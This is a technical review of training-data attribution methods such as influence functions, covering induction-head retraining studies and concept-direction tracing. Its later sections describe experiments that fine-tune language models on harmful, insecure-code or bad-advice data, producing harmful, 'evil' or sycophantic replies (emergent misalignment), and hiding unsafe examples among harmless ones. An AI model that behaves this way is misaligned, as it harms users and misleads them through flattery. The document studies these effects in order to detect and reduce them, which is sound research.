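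Estimating the LDS now takes less compute. Vary and colleagues measure the seed variance from as few as two runs per subset and correct for it, instead of averaging it out over more runs. They also correct a bias in rank correlations computed from few subsets. On CIFAR-10, estimates from 32 subsets with this second correction were as accurate as estimates from 96 without it.

### Fragility in deep networks

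*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) remains the standard citation for doubts about influence functions. Its experiments used datasets ranging from small tables of flower measurements to ImageNet, a very large photo collection. Influence estimates were fairly accurate in shallow networks, often wrong in the 50-layer ResNet-50, and highly imprecise on ImageNet. Accuracy also depended on the network's width, the choice of test image, and weight decay.

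Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) re-examined these experiments in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*. They first checked that influence functions work where the loss is convex, as the derivation assumes, and then examined the metrics and procedures researchers use for validation. Later measurements of seed noise give even more reason to suspect these validation methods. In the image classifier above, noise from the seed is larger than the effect of replacing half the training set, so retraining a few models reveals little about the effect of one image.

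Noise is only part of the explanation, though. On GPT-2 small, Vary and colleagues got an LDS of 0.464 with EK-FAC scores averaged over ten models. Correcting for the noise that remains with five seeds would raise it only to about 0.48. Most of the gap to a perfect score must come from errors in the influence estimates or from non-additive effects.

Influence functions give partial information about groups of examples in models of around a hundred million weights. Their accuracy for single examples in large pretrained models is still mostly unknown. In *DATE-LM*, a benchmark for attribution on language models, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) note that even the LDS needs hundreds of retrained models, and they call it infeasible at larger scales.

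### Word overlap as a rival

A search engine can sometimes find the "source" of an answer without looking at the model. In *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned a language model, mT5, on sentences expressing facts, and selected facts that it got wrong before fine-tuning and right afterwards. For each fact, they tested whether attribution methods ranked the sentences that stated it above a few hundred distractors. They compared these methods with BM25, a standard search formula that ranks texts by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight.

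The measure was the mean reciprocal rank. A query scores 100 if the highest-ranked correct sentence comes first, 50 if it comes second, 33 if third, and so on. BM25 scored 77.6. TracIn got at most 62.4 and similarity of internal representations 64.3. The best combination of the two reached 67.7.

In a second experiment, Akyürek and colleagues invented 5,000 entities and gave each one four spellings, such as "entity-4" and "IV-entity", so that a query and its source shared fewer words. The model could not have learned these facts before. TracIn scored 100 and BM25 scored 87.7. This supports their explanation that word overlap had favoured BM25 on the real facts, and that gradients contain little information about a fact the model had already partly learned.

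Later evidence is mixed. *FASTTRACK* (2024) reports that paraphrasing the text sharply reduced BM25's precision and recall, but that TracIn also missed supporting sentences with different wording. *DataDignity* (2026) trained a scoring model to find source documents. For answers from TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-weight model, the right document was in the top ten 78% of the time, but only 24% after synonym substitution. Jiao and colleagues now paraphrase text in their fact-tracing test to remove the overlap in wording. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which TrackStar still did worse than BM25 at finding text that states a fact, and another in which supporting documents were in EK-FAC's top 500 in only 30–55% of cases.

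BM25 remains hard to beat for finding text that states a fact. But a document that never mentions Poland can still make "Warsaw" a more likely answer by teaching the model that city names follow "the capital of". Matlin and colleagues describe work that found influential examples of this kind. A search test counts these examples as errors, and only retraining can show whether that is correct.

### Do influence functions work on language models?

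Li and colleagues tested the methods on Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, which each have about 7 billion weights. They fine-tuned the models with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. In one experiment, they mixed 20 harmful question-and-answer pairs with harmless ones. The fine-tuned model then gave harmful answers to new prompts, and they used each method to pick the training example most responsible. The figures below show how often, for Llama, that example was one of the harmful ones.

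| Method | 20 harmful, 20 harmless | 20 harmful, 230 harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity, no Hessian | 95.0% | 0.1% |
| LiSSA (iterative estimate of the inverse Hessian) | 95.0% | 0.3% |
| DataInf (a cheaper approximation for LoRA) | 92.5% | 7.3% |
| Similarity of internal representations | 97.5% | 97.7% |

These results are hard to explain as a matter of definition. Fine-tuning on harmless examples alone produced harmful answers 0.5% of the time, while fine-tuning on a mixture that included the harmful pairs produced them about 90% of the time, so the pairs as a group clearly caused the behavior. Yet in one case, the top-ranked source for advice on insider trading was a text about recycling paper.

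Li and colleagues' explanations are less convincing than their results. They argue that the damped inverse Hessian of a large model is close to a multiple of the identity matrix because the Hessian has low rank. But with damping of 0.1, the inverse is 10 in a flat direction and about 0.5 in a direction with a curvature of 2. Gradients tend to lie in the curved directions, since the Gauss-Newton matrix is built from them, so the inverse differs from a multiple of the identity in the directions that matter for influence scores. They also found that harmful and harmless fine-tuning moved the weights by the same distance, 0.13, with opposite effects on safety, but an influence score depends on the direction of the movement as well as the distance.

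LiSSA and plain gradient similarity gave almost identical results, so the curvature correction evidently did very little in this set-up. The study is strong evidence against those estimates and weaker evidence against EK-FAC, which it didn't test. *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) separates K-FAC's three layers of approximation to find which errors harm influence scores most. Large gradients may be another problem. When Akyürek and colleagues stopped scaling gradients to equal length, one version of TracIn lost 33 points.

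Jiao and colleagues did include EK-FAC in their tests. In one, they hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless ones and measured how well different methods found them. Attribution methods did substantially worse when the harmless set also contained refusals of harmful requests, which look similar to the unsafe examples but teach the opposite behavior. No method was best on every task, and in some applications a classifier that doesn't use the model's gradients did as well or better. For pretraining, Sindlinger and colleagues found that high-scoring examples were relevant on average but often lacked the property under study, and that results varied with the property, model size and estimator.

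It is therefore too broad to say either that influence functions work on language models or that they don't. Someone looking for harmful fine-tuning data should probably start with a classifier or representation similarity. Influence scores used to explain a component need to be tested on that component.

### Controls for a component study

The most relevant test is to change the top-ranked examples and retrain. Matlin and colleagues describe a case in which Coalson and colleagues used EK-FAC to trace toxic outputs of a 160-million-weight Pythia model. Dropping the top 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%, and dropping half of them reduced it by 33% but made the model 21% worse on a standard measure of prediction. Acting on small clusters of tokens instead cut toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10. The toxic signal was present, but whole documents were the wrong unit for acting on it,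 a problem that the ranking alone would have hidden.

A change in f after such an intervention isn't enough by itself, because removing or repeating any text changes the training run. Each of these controls rules out a different explanation:

| Control | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|
| Random sequences from the same stretch of training | Any change to the data at that point would have done the same |
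| Sequences matched for length and loss | The method just picks long or difficult texts with large gradients |
| Sequences picked by a simple rule, such as the share of repeated tokens or BM25 | A cheap text search would have found equally effective data |
| Other components, measured in the same runs | The whole model learned faster or slower |

The control sets should contain as many tokens as the selected set, and the researcher should replace whatever is removed with the same kind of text. It also helps to test removing the sequences with the most negative scores. If this changes the head in the same direction as removing the top-scoring sequences, the signs of the scores are wrong, which the LDS might not have revealed.

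The simple rule is the control most likely to match or beat an attribution method, since repetitive text is easy to find by counting. But if both approaches picked mostly the same sequences, a tie would be hard to interpret. It would be more informative to compare repetitive texts that have low influence scores with high-scoring texts that contain little repetition. If only the high-scoring texts affect the head, the attribution method has found something that counting missed.

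### Usefulness at matched cost

Matlin and colleagues propose judging attribution by whether it improves decisions about pretraining data. A ranking of documents applies only to the run it was computed for, but if researchers can work out which property makes the top documents useful, they can filter new data for that property without computing more gradients. Matlin and colleagues would compare this filter with data-selection methods that need less computation, and count the computation spent on discovering the property. If discovery used as much computation as training on 2 billion tokens, the other method should get 2 billion extra tokens of training.

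In one proposed test, researchers find a property using 10 billion tokens, then train models with a billion weights on data filtered from a separate pool. To succeed, the filter must beat the best rival on new tasks without noticeably harming other abilities. Failure on two different target abilities would refute the position being tested at that scale. The proposal includes no original experiments.

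This is a good standard for decisions about training data. It prevents attribution from getting credit for results a word count could produce, and it defines failure in advance. But the proposed minimum of three seeds per method looks too low. By the rule above, three runs per side can reliably detect only differences of about 2.3 times the seed noise or more. The suggested confidence intervals are computed over test questions, so they don't make up for having few training runs.

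Usefulness works less well as a standard for explaining components. Matlin and colleagues say that a successful change to the data doesn't prove the explanation behind it, and that an account of a mechanism needn't help anyone choose data. An influence study might correctly find that training on XML produced a particular head, even if adding XML would make the next model worse. A fair test of that finding would give the influence method and the simple rule the same number of tokens to remove and the same number of retraining runs, then compare how much each changes the head.

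## What retraining showed about induction heads

Chen and colleagues tested their influence scores directly by removing or repeating the top-ranked text and retraining the models. They did this for one induction head and one previous-token head in each of the four smallest Pythia models, which have 14, 31, 70 and 160 million weights. The results are good evidence that influence scores can find text that affects a chosen component. They are much weaker evidence for the team's broader conclusion that induction heads support in-context learning.

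### The experiments

To see the heads form, the team trained all four models from scratch with the official settings and saved them more often than Pythia's developers did. They scored every training sequence in the formation window, in case a few rare sequences turned out to matter. These were the settings for the induction heads:

| Model | Steps scored | Sequences scored | Top sequences repeated | Share | Copies inserted at step |
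|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 1,000–1,999 | 1,024,000 | 100,000 | 9.8% | 900 |
| 31M | 0–1,199 | 1,228,800 | 120,000 | 9.8% | 800 |
| 70M | 0–999 | 1,024,000 | 100,000 | 9.8% | 700 |
| 160M | 0–799 | 819,200 | 100,000 | 12.2% | 600 |

The team deleted sequences by masking their gradients, so that they no longer changed the weights. In the 160M model, the team masked 80,000 sequences instead of 100,000. The settings for previous-token heads were similar, except that the team masked only 10,000 sequences, or 1.4%, in the 160M model. All runs kept Pythia's original seed and data order.

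At 1,024 sequences per step, 100,000 copies make up about 98 training steps, so a model that receives them may improve simply because it trained for longer. The fair comparison is with a model that received the same number of random sequences. The team ran this control and one with random deletions.

### Effects on the heads

Masking the top-ranked sequences delayed or weakened both kinds of head, while masking random sequences made almost no difference. Repeating the top-ranked sequences made the heads form sooner than repeating random ones did. The effects were moderate. Across all heads of the 14M model, the largest change in induction score was about 0.1, compared with a score of 0.4 to 0.5 at the end of the window.

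In the 70M and 160M models, the induction score dropped for a while after the insertion, then rose. Chen and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign that the head was forming faster, but the burst of unusual text may just have disturbed the weights. They suggest this kind of disturbance to explain why spreading the copies over 500 steps worked better than inserting them all at once.

They also reran the scoring with different seeds and got very similar rankings. But all the retraining used Pythia's official seed, so it doesn't show how much the effect would vary with a different one. The overall pattern is unlikely to be due to chance, because it held across four models, two kinds of head and two kinds of intervention. The exact size of any one effect is less certain.

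To test whether counting repeated phrases would have found equally good text, the team built a control set with the same repeated two-token and three-token phrases as the selected sequences, and matched it for entropy (roughly, how varied the tokens are) and kind of source. Repeating the selected sequences still strengthened the head more than repeating the control set. The ranking therefore contains some information that these counts miss, though it could be something simple that a slightly better counting rule might also capture, such as how long the repeated passages are or how far apart they occur. The team used this control only for repeating text, so the deletion results rely on the comparison with random sequences.

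The induction score measures only where a head attends, so the team also tested the head's copying. They gave the 14M model random sequences in which three tokens were followed by a gap and then the first two tokens again, and measured how far the logit of the third token fell when they disabled the head. The treated and control models ranked in the same order as on the induction score, so the interventions changed the head's copying as well as its attention.

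The same three researchers and a fourth had much less success with fine-tuning. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026), they fine-tuned four open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and used EK-FAC to estimate which examples most affected whether a model declines to answer questions that have no reliable answer. Deleting 2.5% of the examples, or doubling their weight, had weak and inconsistent effects that sometimes went in the wrong direction. Other weights didn't produce a consistent pattern either.

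Replacing the responses in the same examples with refusals worked far better, and it also worked better than replacing responses in random examples. The scores were useful for choosing examples to rewrite, but they failed to predict the effect of changing an example's weight, which is what influence functions are meant to predict. The induction-head experiments may have done better because f measured one narrow function, because the team changed around 100,000 similar sequences at once, or because they made the changes while the head was forming. The two studies differ in several ways, so comparing them can't show which of these mattered.

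### What the influential text was

In the 14M model, the sequences with the highest scores for the induction head include an XML file of colour settings, with long, nearly identical blocks of encoded data under successive tags. They also include PHP code that repeats the same variable name, a database of university courses with nearly duplicate rows, and the meaningless "Aczg" string. Some of the text is sensible, such as a topology question and answer full of recurring LaTeX notation.

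Chen and colleagues found these examples by reading sequences from the top 0.1% of the ranking. This gives a good idea of the extreme cases, but it doesn't establish what share of the 100,000 selected sequences was XML, LaTeX or ordinary prose.

Influence was concentrated, but not extremely so. The top 10% of sequences with positive scores accounted for about half of the total positive influence. This total was larger than the total negative influence, so the data overall helped the head form.

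Largely the same text influenced different induction heads. The team compared the rankings for three induction heads and three other heads in the 14M model. The top sequences for the induction heads overlapped heavily with one another and much less with those for the other heads. Removing or repeating text selected for one induction head also changed the others. The method therefore traced the copying mechanism these heads share to a kind of text.

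The team also traced induction heads in OLMo-2-1B and OLMo-2-7B. Top sequences for the 1B model include an alphabetical word list ("embassy embattled embedded") and numbered episodes of a television series, while those for the 7B model include a list of misspellings of "magnesium hydroxide" and a table of monthly figures. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models may learn from more abstract kinds of repetition. A few examples can't establish this, and the OLMo models also had different training data. The team didn't retrain either model, so nobody knows whether removing this text would affect the heads.

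The cost of tracing one head grew much more slowly than the size of the model:

| Model | Hours on one A100 GPU |
|---|---|
| Pythia-14M | 11.6 |
| Pythia-31M | 14 |
| Pythia-70M | 16.8 |
| Pythia-160M | 47.3 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 80 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 384 |

Tracing a head in OLMo-2-7B took only 33 times as long as in the smallest Pythia model, despite the 500-fold difference in size. The limit on this kind of study is retraining, because every comparison needs several training runs. The team gives this as the main reason it retrained nothing larger than the 160M model.

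### Why the heads formed anyway

In most cases, the treated models eventually reached about the same scores as the untreated ones, so the selected text affected how quickly a head formed but not whether it formed.

Chen and colleagues explain this as steady accumulation. In a simplified example, a head needs 1,000 units of push to form, and ordinary training data provide one unit per step. If removing the most influential text halves the push per step, the head takes 2,000 steps to form instead of 1,000. If extra copies of that text provide 200 units early on, it takes 800. The head forms in all three cases. Real influence scores change as the head develops, so the numbers wouldn't be this neat.

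If this account is right, no particular sequence should be essential. The team tested this by replacing the high-influence sequences in steps 1,400 to 1,500 with high-influence sequences from earlier or later in training. Replacements from all three periods they tried worked, and each set did better than random replacements by more than three standard errors. High-influence text was also spread evenly over the window, which fits this account but is weaker evidence than it seems, because Pythia's training data were shuffled beforehand.

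The team then masked a random 95% of the sequences in the window, and the induction score still rose noticeably. This is good evidence against the idea that a few rare documents trigger the head. It isn't evidence that the model needs only a twentieth of the usual training, because masking 95% of the sequences doesn't remove 95% of the training effect. A random 5% of a batch still contains about 51 sequences, and their average gradient points in roughly the same direction as the full batch's, with more noise. Adam also rescales each step, so the steps probably didn't shrink by anything like a factor of 20.

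Copying also helps predict a large share of text. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* reports that 31.7% of the training tokens in its models could have been predicted by finding an earlier occurrence of the same pair of tokens. Its training text came from the Pile, the same collection that Pythia uses. Even if someone removed a tenth of the text and every token in it were predictable in this way, about 24% of the remaining tokens would still be, so learning to copy would still help the model predict much of the text.

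This makes it hard to accept the claim by Chen and colleagues that deletion showed the selected samples to be "necessary for circuit development", because a head that forms later without certain samples doesn't need them. In their conference lay summary, they write that they controlled the "emergence rate" of the circuits, which describes the results much better.

An intervention probably has to weaken the reward for copying throughout the data to affect the outcome. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* describes such an intervention, called HAPAX. The researchers trained a model with a billion weights in the usual way, except that the loss ignored every token the model could have predicted by induction. After 5,000 steps, the model repeated random sequences correctly 13.3% of the time, compared with 93.7% for an ordinary model and 93.5% for a model whose loss ignored the same number of randomly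 chosen tokens. HAPAX models also developed fewer and weaker induction heads. The researchers used a rule to choose which tokens to ignore, without needing influence scores. Such a rule can target the copying signal inside ordinary documents, whereas removing the most repetitive documents leaves most of that signal in place.

### Heads that changed roles

The steady-accumulation account describes copying in the whole model better than it describes individual heads. In the 14M model, the interventions changed the induction heads by different amounts but mostly in the same direction, and all the heads remained induction heads. In the 160M model, one head's induction score fell by 0.26, enough that it stopped working as an induction head, while others grew stronger. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models have more spare heads that can take over a function.

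Experiments on small models trained on synthetic data support this. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) reports that several heads in the same layer became induction heads and that their contributions added up. When the researchers disabled the strongest one, the others could compensate. Each head could also learn the task alone, though more slowly.

Because one head can take over another's function, a retraining study needs to report the scores of all the heads and the model's overall copying accuracy.

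### Synthetic text

The team used the top-ranked text to design synthetic training data. They gave the 2,000 highest-scoring sequences from the 14M model to DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, and asked it to describe their structure while ignoring their content. This produced around 900 distinct patterns. DeepSeek-V3 then wrote a short program for each pattern to generate the data.

The team inserted 100,000 of these sequences into the training of the 14M model, 20,000 each for the 31M and 70M models, and 10,000 for the 160M model. The induction scores at the end of the training interval were:

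| Model | Source of the patterns | Baseline | With synthetic text | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 14M | 0.432 | 0.485 | +12.3% |
| 31M | 14M | 0.472 | 0.523 | +10.8% |
| 70M | 14M | 0.304 | 0.352 | +15.8% |
| 160M | 14M | 0.508 | 0.558 | +9.8% |
| 160M | 160M | 0.508 | 0.521 | +2.6% |

In the 160M model, patterns from the small model worked better than its own patterns, by 0.037. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that the same structures drive induction at every scale, so that a small model can be used to choose data for a larger one. They may be right, but if influence scores identified the best text for a given model, the 160M model's own patterns should have done at least as well. The difference could come from the quality of the generated text or from chance.

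A larger set of runs on the 14M model compared synthetic, natural and random text in four amounts, either inserted at step 900 or spread over steps 900 to 1,400. Synthetic text worked better than the top-ranked natural text in amounts of up to 50,000 sequences but worse at 100,000, probably because the programs that generated it could produce only so much variety.

These experiments don't show whether the tracing was needed. The obvious comparison is with the simplest synthetic repetition, a string of random tokens followed by the same string. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* reports that when such text was mixed into training, induction heads appeared in earlier layers at two of three model sizes. A direct test would add equal amounts of both kinds of synthetic text to the same model's training data.

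### Do induction heads cause in-context learning?

A model does in-context learning when it uses earlier text in its input to improve its predictions, without any change to its weights. Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads are responsible for much of this learning. When they disabled these heads in small models made only of attention layers, almost all in-context learning disappeared. They described the evidence as only suggestive for models that also have neuron layers, as nearly all language models do.

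Chen and colleagues measured in-context learning in their retrained models by how much easier prediction gets as a text goes on:

in-context score = average loss on the first 50 tokens − loss on token 500

Their printed formula subtracts in the opposite order, but they treat a higher score as better. On WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, this score rose and fell with the strength of the induction heads. They call this "direct causal evidence" that the heads support in-context learning, but say they can't entirely rule out hidden confounders.

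The experiment changed the training data, and both the induction heads and the in-context learning score changed in response. This can reveal the heads' effect on in-context learning only if the data affect in-context learning solely through the heads. Text full of repeated tags and variable names probably trains other parts of the model too. It could strengthen heads that copy whole words, or train the neuron layers to predict what usually follows a closing tag. Either change could lower the loss on token 500 even if the induction heads had stayed the same.

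The in-context score also depends heavily on copying. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* tracked a nearly identical measure, the difference in loss between tokens 50 and 500. This difference improved suddenly early in an ordinary model's training, but got worse in the HAPAX model. When the researchers counted only tokens that induction couldn't predict, the sudden improvement disappeared, and the two models did about equally well. So it isn't surprising that stronger copying heads go with a better in-context score.

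Many people use "in-context learning" more broadly, to include tasks such as answering "Cairo" after "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", where the model can't copy the answer from the prompt. The HAPAX researchers tested 34 tasks of this general kind. When they kept the answer out of the prompt's examples, the HAPAX model averaged 22.1% and the ordinary model 15.1%. With standard prompts, the HAPAX model averaged 19.5% and the ordinary model 20.6%. Most of the analysis used one seed, so the HAPAX model may not be better at these tasks. But its results are hard to reconcile with the view that this kind of few-shot learning depends on strong induction heads.

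*Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* describes an attempt to strengthen induction heads instead. The researchers mixed repeated strings of 20 random tokens into the training of models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion weights, using the same amount of computation and three seeds. At the two smaller sizes, induction heads appeared earlier in the network, but performance on few-shot tasks didn't consistently improve. At a billion weights, the model trained only on natural text had stronger early induction heads and did best on a set of simple few-shot tasks. The billion-weight result is compatible with a link between early induction heads and few-shot performance.

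The models trained on repeated random strings also seemed to rely less on their induction heads. At the smallest size, disabling the strongest 2% of induction heads in each layer cut few-shot performance by 22.6% in the natural-text model, but by only 4.9% in the model trained with repeated strings. These figures are noisy, since disabling random heads in the same natural-text model raised its score by 17%. The repeated strings replaced some natural text and made the models worse at general prediction, which may have hidden a benefit from the stronger heads.

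Disabling heads in a finished model avoids the problem of changing the training data, but it can remove more than the researcher intended. In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova disabled the 1% or 3% of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores and used random heads from the same layers as a control. Some of the high-scoring heads may also have been function-vector heads, whose output represents the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) reports that heads that score high on one function tend to score fairly high on the other. The study therefore disabled each kind of head while sparing those that ranked near the top for both, and concluded that function-vector heads drive few-shot learning.

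The evidence is fairly strong that induction heads improve predictions that involve copying. The retraining experiments by Chen and colleagues are consistent with this but add little support for the broader claim about learning tasks from examples.

Combining the two kinds of experiment would help show whether training data affects in-context learning through induction heads or by another route. Researchers could take a model trained with extra repetitive text and one trained with extra random text, disable the induction heads in both, and see whether their in-context learning still differs. The scores below are invented.

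| Condition | Extra random text | Extra repetitive text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All heads working | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Induction heads disabled, if the text works through them | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Induction heads disabled, if it works by another route | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

This test would take little computation because it uses models the team has already trained. It should include tasks like the capital-city example, since a score that mostly measures copying would favour the first explanation. Disabling heads in a finished model can also disrupt later layers that depend on them.

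A more reliable version would prevent the heads from forming. Researchers would train four models, with and without the extra repetitive text, and with and without a penalty on induction-style attention. If the text improved few-shot learning equally with and without the penalty, it would have to be working through another mechanism. The penalty would have to apply to every head, because in the 160M model other heads took over when one weakened. It would also have to cover neighbouring positions, because models in an earlier experiment learned to copy by attending one step away from the penalised position.

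## Attributing concept directions and sparse features

Researchers can use a formula and random tokens to check whether an attention head copies. They have no such formula for concepts like sycophancy or snakes, so they first need a direction or a set of features to represent the concept.

### Probes for snakes and textures

*Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* traced concepts in image classifiers to training images in 2023. The team trained 20 copies of ResNet-18, a small image network, on a tenth of ImageNet, each with a different seed. The networks classified about 45% of new images correctly. The team fitted linear probes for two concepts at several layers. One was snakes, which make up 17 of ImageNet's classes. The other was "high-low frequencies", where a finely detailed area borders a smooth one, like fur against a plain background. The team then scored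 the networks' training images by applying TRAK, the random-projection method, to the probes' predictions.

For snakes, the top images in an early layer had textures common in snakes, and those in deeper layers showed whole snakes.

The team then removed the top 100, 1,000 or 10,000 images for a concept, retrained the networks and fitted new probes at the layer where the two concepts were easiest to detect on average. The new probes were as accurate as the old ones, even with 10,000 images removed and even when each probe could use only a few neurons. The team took this as some evidence that networks learn a concept from a broad range of examples.

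The experiment only weakly supports that conclusion, because the team trained each new probe on the same labelled images. For snakes, those images came from the networks' original training set, so a probe could still learn from pictures that the team had removed from the network's training. The probe only needs features that separate snakes from other things, and features the network learned from lizards or woven baskets might be enough. Unchanged accuracy therefore doesn't show that the network represents snakes as it did before.

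It's also unclear how many snake pictures were removed from the network's training set. There were about 2,200, all of them also used to train the probe, so removing 10,000 images could have removed every snake. If it did, the probe's success shows that general visual features are enough to detect snakes. If most of the snakes stayed, the network still learned from them. Training some networks without any snakes would show how accurate a probe can be when the network has never seen one.

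The result for high-low frequencies is weaker still. The team tested those probes on only 20 images, so one image changes the accuracy by five percentage points. Each network's probes also got the same score no matter how many images the team removed. The study covered only two concepts, one type of network and one attribution method, so it provides little evidence about concepts in general.

### Concept Influence and its shortcuts

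Kowal and colleagues avoid refitting the probe by keeping the direction v fixed. They put the projection f_v(x) = ⟨v, a(x)⟩, for a test input x, into the usual influence formula:

I_v(z) = −∇f_v(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

They call this **Concept Influence**. Their printed formula omits the minus sign, so using it as written reverses the ranking. They approximate H with EK-FAC and count only the weights of attention layers.

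They also try to derive two much faster methods from this formula. Let J_x be the matrix that records how the activations on x change with each weight, and J_z the same matrix for training example z. Let g_z be the gradient of the loss on z with respect to its activations. By the chain rule,

∇f_v(x) = J_xᵀ v and ∇L(z) = J_zᵀ g_z

The second equation holds for weights up to the layer where v lives. Later weights don't affect f_v, so they drop out when the identity matrix replaces H:

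I_v(z) ≈ −vᵀ M g_z, where M = J_x J_zᵀ

M describes how a weight update that changes the activations on the training example carries over to the test input. Kowal and colleagues replace M with the identity matrix too, which leaves

I_v(z) ≈ −vᵀ g_z

The vector −g_z is the direction in which the activations would have to move to make the training reply more likely. The next step replaces it with the difference between two sets of activations, one from the training reply and one from the reply the model would have given to the same prompt. The result is **projection difference**, which comes from earlier work at Anthropic on directions for personality traits:

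projection difference = vᵀ [a(prompt, training reply) − a(prompt, model's own reply)]

Leaving out the model's own reply gives the **vector filter**:

vector filter = vᵀ a(prompt, training reply)

| Step | Status | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Chain rule | Exact | Nothing |
| H becomes the identity | Approximation | Curvature |
| M becomes the identity | Assumption | Whether the change carries over to the test input |
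| −g_z becomes a difference in activations | Assumption | How training would actually move the activations |
| Drop the model's own reply | Omission | What the model already does |

Kowal and colleagues describe both shortcuts as first-order approximations of Concept Influence. That is a fair description of −vᵀ M g_z, but the later steps are substitutions whose errors the derivation does not bound.

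A single linear layer shows what replacing M can do. Suppose the activations are a = Wh, where h is the layer's input, and only W counts. The gradient of f_v is then v h_xᵀ and the gradient of the loss is g_z h_zᵀ, so with H as the identity the score is

I_v(z) ≈ −(v · g_z)(h_x · h_z)

The second factor measures how similar the two inputs are at that layer. If two training examples both have −v · g_z = 1, but their similarities to the test input are 0.9 and 0.1, their scores are 0.9 and 0.1. If M is the identity, both score 1. The shortcuts should therefore work best when the training prompts resemble the test prompts, and worse when they differ, as when a researcher studies how wrong answers to maths problems affect replies about revenge.

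The two shortcuts can also disagree with each other. Suppose v represents sycophancy, and a fine-tuning set contains these two replies:

| Training reply | Its projection (vector filter) | Projection of the model's own reply | Projection difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.8 |

The vector filter ranks A first because A is the more flattering reply. But the model already flatters the user almost as much on that prompt, so training on A would change it little. B is milder, but training on it would change the model much more, so projection difference ranks B first. For predicting what fine-tuning will change, ranking B first is probably better.

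The vector filter takes less computation because the model doesn't have to write any replies. Kowal and colleagues timed the methods on 1,000 training examples. The last column extends their figures to a million examples.

| Method | Seconds per 1,000 examples | Time for a million |
|---|---|---|
| Vector filter | 57 | 16 hours |
| Projection difference | 142 | 39 hours |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 | 13.5 days |
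| Ordinary influence function | 1,161 | 13.4 days |

The times for the last two methods exclude computing the inverse Hessian, so the real gap is wider. Both shortcuts also need only the base model, so a researcher can use them to screen data before fine-tuning.

### Tests on emergent misalignment

Kowal and colleagues tested these methods on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad data makes it behave harmfully in unrelated situations. They fine-tuned the open models Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on four datasets: biased and conspiratorial opinions, insecure code, bad medical advice, and wrong answers to school maths problems. Each dataset was half bad data and half harmless data.

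A language model then scored the fine-tuned models' replies from 0 to 100 for two traits, "evil" and sycophancy. The gradient-based methods used the five highest-scoring replies as test inputs. The team ranked the training examples with each method, removed the highest- or lowest-ranked ones, and fine-tuned again.

Across the datasets and traits, Concept Influence changed the trait scores more than ordinary influence functions did. The shortcuts also did well when the bad data resembled the test questions, as the opinions and medical advice did. They did much worse with the maths errors, as one would expect from dropping M, and the vector filter sometimes failed completely to find the harmful examples there.

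For sycophancy in Qwen, projection difference did best on the opinions and medical data. Kowal and colleagues suggest this is because the model was already somewhat sycophantic before fine-tuning, so it helped to subtract what the model would have said anyway, as in the example of replies A and B. But this explanation fits the Llama results less well, since the vector filter did particularly well there on the same two datasets.

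Training on selected data could also have a stronger effect than training on the whole dataset. According to the summary by Kowal and colleagues, Qwen's evil score was about 1 after training on the full insecure-code set and about 10 after training on the highest-ranked subset. They conclude that a small fraction of the data can dominate misalignment.

A simpler explanation for this result, though, is that the selected subset had a much higher concentration of bad data. Half of the full set was harmless, and a good ranking puts mostly bad examples at the top. Anyone with the labels could have produced such a subset without influence scores. Showing that some bad examples matter more than others requires comparing them with other bad examples.

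Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, with no good advice mixed in. They then asked the model 44 questions, ten times each, and had another model score the replies for alignment. Their f was an output target, not a concept direction. It weighted each reply by how much its alignment score differed from the average for the same question, so whatever the replies had in common largely cancelled out.

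They removed 20% of the examples in several ways and fine-tuned 12 times for each, with different seeds and data orders:

| Examples removed | Misaligned replies afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | About 45% |
| Random 20% | About 45% |
| 20% with the highest influence | About 40% |
| 20% with the lowest influence | Almost 55% |
| 20% that a harmfulness classifier rated worst | No significant change |
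| 20% that the classifier rated least harmful | About 47% |

Removing the lowest-scoring fifth of the bad advice made the model more misaligned, which a simple division into good and bad data wouldn't predict. Repeating some of the remaining examples to keep the number of training steps constant made almost no difference. The team also split the data into tenths by influence and trained on each separately. Compared with a random tenth, the most influential tenth raised the misalignment rate by about 20 percentage points and the least influential lowered it by about 20. The rate generally fell from the most to the least influential tenth, though not at every step.

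These results are stronger evidence than the half-and-half experiments, because all the examples were bad and the team compared the scores with random removal and a classifier. However, part of the effect apparently arises because the model learns the narrow task less well from some low-scoring examples. After training on the least influential fifth, it gave bad career advice slightly less than 80% of the time, compared with about 95% after training on the full set.

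Paulo and colleagues also ran a version with equal amounts of good and bad advice. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the WildGuard classifier scored 0.9998 at telling the two apart, and EK-FAC influence scored 0.917. A test that plants bad examples and counts how many each method finds would therefore have ranked the classifier higher. But removing data by influence changed the misalignment rate at least as much as removing it with the classifier.

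Scores computed with one model helped filter data for another, but each model's own scores worked best. A researcher who traces a trait in a small model should expect to find the kind of text that matters in a larger one, but not the same top-ranked examples.

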